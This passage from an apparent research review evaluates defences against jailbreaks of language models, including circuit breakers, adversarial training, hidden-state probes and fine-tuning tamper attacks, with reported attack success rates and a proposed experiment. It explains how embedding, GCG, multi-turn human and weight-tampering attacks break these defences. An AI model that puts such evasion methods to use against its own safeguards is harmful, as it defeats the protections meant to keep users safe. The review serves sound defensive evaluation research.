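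Defensive training can widen the gap between meeting GCG's objective and actually getting a harmful answer. R2D2 and CAT lower the probability of particular harmful answers, and GCG is designed to raise nearly the same probabilities. A GCG test therefore partly repeats the training objective and could miss other harmful answers the model can still give. RR often lets the opening words through and derails what follows, so GCG can produce its target opening while the attack still counts as a failure.

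Saved prompts worked on some earlier model and may not suit the new one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

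Tuning an attack to a defence doesn't always make it stronger. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studies a related problem, instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads, and compares fixed and adaptive versions of three attacks on eight defences. The fixed version did better in 8 of the 24 cases, so an evaluator should run both and keep the higher attack success rate. The paper uses the difference between the two rates to measure how far a fixed test overstates robustness, which is reasonable if someone has made a serious attempt at the adaptive attack.

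A good adaptive test also keeps the attacker's practice requests separate from the test requests. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a new attacker from scratch for each pairing of model and defence. The attacker practises on 15 harmful behaviours and is then tested on 85 others. Success on the 85 points to a general weakness rather than an attack fitted to the practice requests. The paper's defence trains on hidden states but isn't circuit breaking. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it cut the success rate of fixed prompts from 62.6% to zero, so testing with those prompts alone would have suggested near-complete protection.

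### The embedding attack on RR

An unlimited attack on the embeddings should always succeed, so the easiest way to spot a test that may be too weak is to look for a low success rate. For representation rerouting (RR), Zou and colleagues reported embedding attack success rates of only 15.7% on Mistral 7B and 9.6% on Llama 3 8B.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reran the attack on both released models with different settings. Under the original counting rule, the ASR rose to 57.2% and 51.7%. It reached 100% on both models when a request counted as broken if any of several answers was harmful. The looser rule suits a published model, because anyone who downloads it can generate as many answers as they like.

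The HarmBench judge scored these answers. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 random answers by hand and found one wrongly marked as harmful, so the judge's errors are unlikely to account for most of the increase. RR may still lower the quality of the answers an embedding attack produces, since StrongREJECT counted far fewer successes than the HarmBench judge in Simko and colleagues' embedding test.

The attack also reached 100% on three ordinary models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. Schwinn and Geisler didn't run it on R2D2 or CAT, so their result refutes the claim that RR resists embedding attacks but doesn't show that RR resists them less well than those methods.

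The weak embedding attack affects the comparison of R2D2 and RR on Mistral 7B. R2D2's embedding ASR of 46.3% came from the same attack as RR's and would probably also rise under a stronger one. If both embedding ASRs were 100%, the mean over prefilled answers, embedding changes and hidden-state changes would be 37% for RR and 59% for R2D2, instead of 8.9% and 41.3%. RR would still lead, but by less, provided that the other two attacks were strong enough. Cygnet's reported embedding ASR of 7.9% is doubtful for the same reason, and outsiders can't check it because the weights aren't public.

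### Adaptive attacks through the prompt

Adaptive text attacks have also weakened the claims for RR's robustness. Geisler and colleagues raised the ASR on the RR version of Llama 3 from 2% to 50%. Their attack also roughly doubled the ASR on ordinary Llama 3, so part of the rise comes from the attack being stronger in general. Simko and colleagues reached only 13.8% on the released RR model with what appears to be the same kind of attack. A smaller search or a stricter judge could explain the difference, and a developer who saw only the lower figure would be too confident in RR.

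Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers. They checked the successful attacks by hand, which matters because circuit breakers produce so much broken text. They deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power an attack would need. They warn against using their figures to rank the 12 defences, because each was tested differently.

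Their explanation for the failure doesn't quite fit RR. They argue that training on ready-made attacks doesn't generalise to new ones, and they include circuit breakers among the defences that train this way, but RR doesn't use such attacks. They add that, in earlier work on image models, only adversarial training that searched for attacks inside the training loop gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in the loop. That would favour R2D2, CAT and LAT over RR, but none of these was among the 12 defences, so the argument is untested here.

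### Human testers in long conversations

All these attacks fit into a single message, but people can approach a harmful request gradually over several messages. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced testers attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B on 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three testers could try each request, for up to 30 minutes each. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and a GPT-4o-based judge both confirmed it.

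The table compares their results with the rate at which at least one of six automated attacks succeeded (the at-least-one ASR). DERTA is a form of refusal training that also teaches the model to refuse partway through an answer. The automated-attack figure for Cygnet comes from Zou and colleagues, who used only some of the six attacks.

| Model | Automated attacks, at least one (%) | Human testers (%) | Average minutes per successful human attack |
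|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3 | 51.7 | 13.9 |
| LAT | 10.0 | 75.4 | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 68.3 | 87.9 | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 0 | 70.4 | 16.5 |

This test does compare RR with an adversarially trained model, LAT. The automated attacks broke 20 requests against RR and 24 against LAT, which is no real difference. The human testers broke 124 against RR and 181 against LAT, a gap too large to be explained by chance in the choice of requests.

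Part of the gap between RR and LAT could come from the testers. The group changed during the project, and the testers' comments suggest that they attacked RR first and LAT last, so they would have had more practice by the time they reached LAT. Successful attacks on LAT also took longer on average. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing defences on these figures, so the result is moderate evidence that RR resists attacks in conversation better than LAT.

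The study reports no results from human attacks on undefended Llama 3, so it can't show how much protection either method adds. It also leaves out CAT and defences that train against a particular attack, such as R2D2. Cygnet did better than RR against automated attacks, but human testers broke it more often, which is a reason not to rank models by automated attacks. However, the testers reached Cygnet through a commercial interface with its own settings, which may have affected the result.

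The testers also noticed a drawback for ordinary users. Once the RR model had produced gibberish, it kept doing so until they restarted the conversation or returned to an earlier point. A user who triggers the circuit breaker by accident would have to do the same.

### Changes to the weights

None of the five methods in the comparison trains directly against changes to the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods, including RR, for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, using five attacks through the prompt and six that tamper with the hidden states or the weights.

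The table shows the accuracy of some of these models on multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%. The last two columns give the share of the lost accuracy that the best tampering attack restored, and the MT-Bench conversation score. ELM trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, and TAR trains a model to withstand simulated fine-tuning.

| Method | Accuracy before attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Lost accuracy restored by tampering | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
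|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | | 7.8 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | all | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% | 1.2 |

RR had the best overall unlearning score, 0.96 where 1 is ideal. Che and colleagues calculate this score before any attack, combining how much knowledge the method removed with how useful the model remained. O'Brien and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that circuit breaking is state of the art for tamper resistance, which the table doesn't support. RR was among the strongest methods against prompt attacks, but tampering restored more of the lost accuracy with RR than with RMU. TAR resisted tampering best, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation. Adding LAT to RMU worsened the results in all three accuracy columns, so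 this benchmark provides no evidence that LAT helps against tampering.

Che and colleagues report that 16 fine-tuning steps were enough to restore the knowledge, although their list of settings includes a few runs of up to 50. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text also quickly undid RR in their models, with or without LAT. A user who adapts a published model for a legitimate purpose could therefore remove its protection by accident. Their models pretrained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on dangerous biology texts.

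Applying RR to the filtered models also made them more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to changes in the hidden states. None of these models resisted fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who starts from someone else's chat model can't use it.

Fine-tuning defeats refusals as well as knowledge removal, though these are different tasks. Che and colleagues also attacked nine public versions of Llama 3 8B, including the released RR and LAT models, and tampering defeated the refusals of every version trained for safety.

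In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and kept only results where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a hard exam benchmark. Under the worst attack, every model had a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models included the released RR, LAT, ReFAT and TAR versions of Llama 3 8B and the contrastive successor to RR from Simko and colleagues. The result weakens the claims made for all five defences, but this shared lower bound doesn't rank them.

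Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found the same overconfidence about tampering defences as about jailbreak defences. Papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

Tampering tests are useful even for a model whose weights stay private, because they take little compute. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks needed 1 to 16 forward and backward passes each, compared with at least 5,120 forward passes for GCG. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models with biology knowledge removed. It matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, on 60 of the 65.

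A developer can therefore treat the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what unseen prompts might extract. The result is less useful for choosing between defences against jailbreaks, because Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering success and prompt success across the nine Llama 3 versions, though nine models are too few to settle the question.

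## Why a target in the hidden states might cover more attacks, and where the argument fails

RR resisted most standard attacks without training on any of them, and attackers who studied it then broke it. Both results bear on the argument that Zou and colleagues give for the method. They call RR attack-agnostic: its protection shouldn't depend on how an attacker gets the model to misbehave, because the internal state behind a harmful output "is independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". The argument has three premises:

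1. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model writes harmful text.
2. While it writes harmful text, the model passes through hidden states that training can recognise.
3. If training disrupts those states, no attack can get the harmful text out.

If all three hold, a defender can stop collecting attacks and collect harmful outputs instead.

### Swapping a list of attacks for a list of harms

A successful jailbreak produces harmful text almost by definition, because a judge scores the attack by reading the answer. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that RR does not defend against attacks that make a model mislabel an image, since the wrong label is not harmful in itself. They also restrict their results to single-turn conversations. Over several turns, an attacker can collect an answer in pieces that each look harmless, which may partly explain why human testers did so much better against RR than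 automated attacks.

Harms are easier to list than attacks, because a developer's usage policy already names most categories of harm and people invent new prompts much faster than new kinds of harm. But RR's protection still depends on which harms are listed. In the experiment with six harm categories, Zou and colleagues found that protection on a category depended largely on how close it was to the training data. They also added new harmful examples when they moved from chat to images and function calls.

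Translation is another test because it changes the text but not the harm. The table shows ASRs in percent and the share of the original model's successes that survived RR.

| Language | Mistral 7B, before and after RR | Share surviving | Llama 3 8B, before and after RR | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 50.7 → 6.6 | 13% | 26.6 → 3.7 | 14% |
| Mandarin | 50.7 → 7.4 | 15% | 24.8 → 3.3 | 13% |
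| Ukrainian | 50.7 → 9.1 | 18% | 21.1 → 3.3 | 16% |
| Thai | 31.2 → 12.8 | 41% | 22.4 → 2.9 | 13% |
| Guarani | 14.5 → 4.1 | 28% | 16.2 → 5.0 | 31% |
| Zulu | 6.6 → 3.7 | 56% | 4.6 → 2.9 | 63% |

RR removed about 86% of successful attacks in Italian and Mandarin, but only about 70% in Guarani and less than half in Zulu. One would expect this gap if the harmful states in Guarani and Zulu only partly overlap with the states in the training text. The Zulu figures are weak evidence, since a judge that wrongly flags 2 or 3% of answers as harmful would produce the same pattern. The Guarani figures are harder to explain that way.

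### Can training recognise harmful states?

The best evidence that harmful answers produce recognisable hidden states comes from the probes that Zou and colleagues compared with RR. The probes read the hidden states at one layer (layer 16 in Mistral, the last layer in Llama 3) and stopped the answer at any token they classified as harmful. One version is linear, and the other is a small network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. These are the ASRs on Mistral, in percent, with the means recalculated from the rows because two of the published averages don't match them.

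| Attack | No defence | Linear probe | Network probe | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| Human-written prompts | 77.4 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| TAP, with prompts built on another model | 85.8 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 17.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| Changes to input embeddings | 92.1 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| **Mean** | 80.4 | 17.2 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

The network probe achieved about 95% of RR's reduction on Mistral and 87% on Llama 3, and even the linear probe achieved 91% and 80%. A defender could therefore get most of RR's gain against these attacks just by monitoring the hidden states and stopping the answer.

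Watching every token helps because the attacker has to get past the detector every time. Suppose a probe has only a 5% chance of catching each harmful token, independently of the others. An answer of 100 harmful tokens then goes undetected with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%. Real detection errors are correlated, so the true figure would be higher. False alarms also accumulate, so to keep them to 3.5% of harmless answers of that length, the probe can wrongly flag only about one token in 2,800.

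RR's remaining lead is largest on plain requests and TAP prompts, which are both fluent text. The probes use only the answer, while RR's loss also covers the user's request, so RR may be reacting to the request as well. That would fit its weaker result on the embedding attack, which adds meaningless vectors to the input and where the network probe did slightly better than RR. Training RR with the loss on answers only would test this.

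The probes had an easier test than the RR model because the attacks did not target them, whereas GCG and the embedding attack could use the RR model's gradients. The probe result therefore supports only the claim that harmful states are recognisable when the attacker isn't trying to disguise them.

DERTA's results count against "watching the whole answer" as a complete explanation. Its refusal training also covers more than the opening words, yet automated attacks broke it on about eight times as many requests as they did RR. The two methods used different training data, but a gap that large suggests that how the answer is stopped matters. A probe halts generation by an external rule, and RR disrupts the hidden states so that the model has little to continue from, while DERTA relies on the model to choose a refusal in the middle of a harmful sentence.

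### What training without attacks shows

RR cut the average ASR by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3 with no attacks in its training data. CAPO gave no protection when trained without its embedding attack. These results seem to strongly support a loss on hidden states, since only RR uses one.

The comparison is weaker than that because removing the attack from CAPO also removes most of the training. Without the attack, CAPO's score starts at zero, and training only has to raise it to 2 when $\beta$ is 0.25. In the worked example given with CAPO's loss, the attack lowered the score to −29, so training had to raise it by 31, about fifteen times as far.

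The training data also differ, since RR uses a few thousand complete harmful answers while CAPO uses harmful requests with one fixed refusal sentence. The test of CAPO without attacks used Gemma 2B, which is much smaller than the models in the RR tests. Xhonneux and colleagues showed only that their own recipe needs the attack. A refusal-training run on the same complete harmful answers as RR, with a loss that doesn't stop after a small shift, would be a fairer comparison with RR.

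### Disrupted on the training text, intact elsewhere

The argument fails in claiming that disrupting the hidden states stops every attack, partly because those states depend on the attack. The state for each token of an answer depends on all the text before it, including the prompt, so two jailbreaks that lead to the same harmful sentence give that sentence different states. RR's training recipe relies on this dependence. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues deleted the harmful requests from the training examples because such requests mostly produce states that lead to a refusal. This lowered the ASR, though some of the reduction may come from no longer applying the loss to the requests.

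RR also offers no guarantee for inputs outside its training set. It minimises the average similarity between old and new hidden states on the harmful text in that set. An attack-agnostic defence would have to keep the maximum similarity low across all prompts an attacker could find, and RR has no inner loop to search for the worst one.

The rerouting loss can be zero even when an attacker can still produce the original harmful hidden state. Suppose the original lower layers pass their input through unchanged, so that a harmful input (3, 4) gives the hidden state (3, 4), which the later layers turn into harmful text. If RR teaches the lower layers to rotate everything by a quarter turn, the same input gives (−4, 3). The cosine with the old state is then zero, and so is the rerouting loss. But an attacker who feeds in (4, −3) gets the state (3, 4) back. The later layers still turn that state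 into harmful text, because RR trains adapters only up to layer 20 and leaves the last 11 layers unchanged.

A real network is not a rotation, and the retain loss stops RR from changing everything at once, so only experiments can show whether an attacker can find the equivalent of (4, −3). An attacker who can choose embeddings freely seems able to, since the retuned embedding attack had a 100% success rate. It is harder with text alone, but Nasr and colleagues managed it with a lot of compute.

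Adding an adversary during training would expose the problem if the loss compares the right states. If it compares the attacked state with the original model's state on the clean harmful text, the cosine in the example is 1 and the loss penalizes the attacked state. If it uses the original model's state on the attacked input, which is (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the attack goes unpenalized. Anyone combining RR with LAT should check which comparison their code uses.

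### Why small changes to embeddings protect against real text

Continuous adversarial training has the opposite difficulty. It does search for a worst case, but only among inputs that no user can type.

The ball around a token has a radius of 0.05 to 0.075 times the average embedding length, which is far too small to reach another token. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 1.41 average lengths apart, or 19 to 28 times the radius. A suffix also adds new tokens, and CAT perturbs only the tokens of the request. No suffix attack is therefore among the perturbations that CAT trains on, yet CAT does protect against suffixes.

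A first-order calculation gives one likely reason. For a small radius, the strongest perturbation raises the log-probability of the harmful answer by about

$$\epsilon\sum_i \|g_i\|_2$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the embedding of token $i$. Training against the perturbation therefore pushes these gradients down. GCG uses the same kind of gradient to pick its token swaps, and the gain it can predict from one swap is at most the gradient's length times the distance between the two embeddings. Suppose the gradient has length 4, measured per average embedding length. The best predicted gain is 1.41 × 4 = 5.6 units of log-probability. If training cuts the gradient to 1, the gain drops to 1.4.

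This explanation has two gaps. A token swap is a large change to the input, and a gradient is accurate only for small changes. A flatter gradient could also make GCG search badly while harmful suffixes still exist, which is the problem Carlini warned about.

The argument still implies that CAT should transfer well to attacks that follow embedding gradients and less well to attacks that rewrite the request in fluent prose. The tests in *MIXAT* fit this prediction. The table averages those results over six base models, using the CAT models retrained for that comparison.

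| Model | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 68.3 | 86.3 |
| CAT | 15.8 | 69.6 |
| MixAT | 15.4 | 7.9 |

CAT removed 77% of the GCG successes and only 19% of the PAIR successes.

Fu and Wang trained six models with CAT and got partly different results. GCG success fell by 74%, from 54.1% to 14.3%, which agrees well with the earlier result, but PAIR success also fell by 77%, from 42.3% to 9.7%. Their PAIR attack was weaker to begin with, and they averaged over five attempts per prompt. Several of their CAT models had also become much worse at conversation, Mistral most of all, and a model that can no longer answer well will look safer under any attack. The transfer to GCG looks reliable, but CAT alone isn't a dependable defense against rewritten prompts.

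### What the theory of continuous training proves

Fu and Wang also give a proof, for a model simple enough to solve. A linear transformer sees $N$ worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to $\epsilon$. At test time the attacker shifts the last $M$ examples themselves, by up to $\rho$ each. The error under attack is then at most

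$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The radius $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius in embedding space lowers the bound on attacks in input space. Fu and Wang take this as the explanation of why CAT works.

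How much the radius helps depends on its size relative to $\sigma_{\min}$. With the singular values held fixed, a radius of $0.5\sigma_{\min}$ lowers the first term by 6%, a radius of $\sigma_{\min}$ lowers it by 50%, and a radius of $2\sigma_{\min}$ lowers it by 94%. In practice, the same training also determines the singular values, so they could change with the radius. The $O(1)$ term doesn't shrink.

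Their formula for the trained model shows where the robustness comes from. Take inputs that are single numbers with variance 1, an embedding that multiplies by 1, and many worked examples. The trained model then predicts about

$$\frac{y}{1+\epsilon^2}$$

where $y$ is the right answer. At a radius of 1 it predicts half the right answer, and at a radius of 3 a tenth. The attacker's influence on the prediction shrinks by the same factor. In this theory the model becomes robust by relying less on its prompt, and with a very large radius it ignores the prompt and always predicts zero. The counterpart in a chat model is one that refuses everything, and Xhonneux and colleagues saw something close to it when their most protected Gemma model scored zero on MMLU.

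The proof also assumes a special starting point for the weights, embeddings no larger than the inputs, and a surrogate loss. The accompanying experiments all used a radius of 0.05, so they don't test the main prediction. The seven Gemma models, with radii between 0.00125 and 0.3, are better evidence for that prediction.

Fu and colleagues found that resisting a suffix of length $M$ takes training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt M$. The chat models in that work trained on real GCG suffixes, so the result shows that robustness can extend beyond the attacks in the training set, from short suffixes to long ones, but not that it transfers from embeddings to tokens. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present it as highlighting the effectiveness of continuous training.

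### The coverage account in *MIXAT*

*MIXAT* explains transfer geometrically. Harmful prompts occupy some region of embedding space. CAT covers small balls around the plain requests, and MixAT also covers balls around rewritten requests. To support this, the paper compares six versions of one harmful request (plain, with a GCG suffix, and rewritten, each with and without an embedding attack), using a separate text-encoding model built on Llama 3 to measure their similarity. The rewritten prompt with the embedding attack was the least similar to the original request and, overall, closer to the GCG prompts.

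One request is weak evidence, and similarity in a text encoder isn't the distance that limits the training attack. Moving further from the original request also isn't always more dangerous. When the embedding attack ran on another rewriting of the same request, the model produced only a few repeated words.

The ASRs are a better test of the account. If MixAT's training points lie closer to GCG prompts, MixAT should resist GCG better than CAT does. Across the six base models, the GCG ASR is about the same for both, at 15.4% for MixAT and 15.8% for CAT, and on Llama 3 MixAT did worse. Its whole advantage comes from the rewriting attacks, where training moved the centre of the ball to the right place. So the account holds for the family of attacks MixAT trains on, but there is little sign that coverage spreads to suffixes.

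### The correlation of 0.99

Xhonneux and colleagues offer a more direct link between embeddings and text. From the correlation of $r=0.99$ ($p=0.0075$) between the embedding-attack loss and the GCG loss, they conclude that continuous attacks can stand in for discrete ones. Those two figures fit only a sample of four models. The usual test converts $r$ into

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compares it with a $t$ distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For four models the two-sided p-value works out to exactly $1-r$. A p-value of 0.0075 then means $r=0.9925$, which rounds to 0.99. No other number of models fits:

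| Models | p-value for any $r$ that rounds to 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.0004 to 0.002 |
| 7 | below 0.0001 |

The usual 95% interval for the correlation across the four points is about 0.68 to 0.9999, and the interval is only a rough approximation with so few points.

Embedding and GCG losses can also correlate highly across a few models that differ greatly in strength, even if the two losses rank models of similar strength differently. Suppose three weakly trained models have embedding losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 and GCG losses of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The correlation among these three is −0.5, but adding a model with an embedding loss of 10 and a GCG loss of 14.9 raises it to 0.9997. The real models may not look like this, but the related set of seven did include one that had a GCG loss of about 14.9 and was no longer useful.

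Even a perfect correlation would be evidence about only one family of attacks. Both attacks are designed to make the same harmful answer more probable, so their agreement isn't surprising. PAIR works differently, and the CAT models in *MIXAT* show how far its results can diverge from GCG's.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most of the disputes above depend on the two choices described at the start: where training perturbs the model and where it applies the loss. A test that crosses these choices needs four kinds of model: refusal training, RR, LAT, and RR combined with LAT. O'Brien and colleagues and Simko and colleagues compared RR with and without an adversary but kept the loss on hidden states, so their comparisons don't show how much a perturbation adds to an output loss on the same data.

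For the result to mean anything, the four have to share everything else:

- **Base model and adapters.** Use the same chat model, with adapters in the same layers. RR's usual limit at layer 20 would otherwise count as part of the loss.
- **Data.** Use the same complete harmful answers, refusals and harmless conversations. The output loss should cover the whole answer, so that refusal training isn't handicapped by seeing only opening words.
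- **Adversary.** Use the same layers, radius and number of steps with both losses, and have it raise the probability of the harmful answer each time.
- **Tuning.** No attack prompts should guide the choice of settings. Zou and colleagues used some for RR.
- **Usefulness.** For each method, take the strongest setting that refuses no more than 5% of harmless requests, counting gibberish as refusal.

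A budget of 20 A100-hours is enough for 60 RR runs or three LAT runs, so equal compute would let RR search many more settings. That is an advantage for a developer, but it makes it harder to tell whether a difference in results comes from the mechanism or from the wider search. A cleaner comparison gives every method the same number of settings to try, and a second comparison can then equalise the hours.

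The different explanations predict different results:

| What produces broad coverage | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| The loss on hidden states | RR beats refusal training, and adding LAT to RR changes little |
| The perturbation | LAT beats refusal training, and RR with LAT beats RR by a similar margin |
| Both together | Only RR with LAT holds up under adaptive attacks |
| Supervising the whole answer | Refusal training on complete answers comes close to RR |

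The number to estimate is the interaction, meaning how much more the perturbation helps one loss than the other:

$$(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{RR+LAT}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{RR}})-(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{LAT}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{refusal}})$$

With 240 requests and ASRs around 30%, each rate has a standard error of 3 points and the interaction has one of about 6. Only an interaction of 12 points or more would be distinguishable from noise, although using the same requests for all four models should lower that threshold somewhat. The attacks also have to be strong, because if RR already holds an attack to 2%, there is no room to measure an effect of the perturbation.

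The test should hold out harm categories as well as attack families, because RR depends on a list of harms. It should also include an adaptive attack on each model. Three training seeds per method make 12 models. Running GCG on 240 requests for each model would take 960 to 1,730 A100-hours in total, or roughly $1,400 to $2,600 at $1.50 an hour, which is far more than the training would cost. Running GCG on only one seed per method would cut that to a third, and cheaper attacks can test the other seeds.
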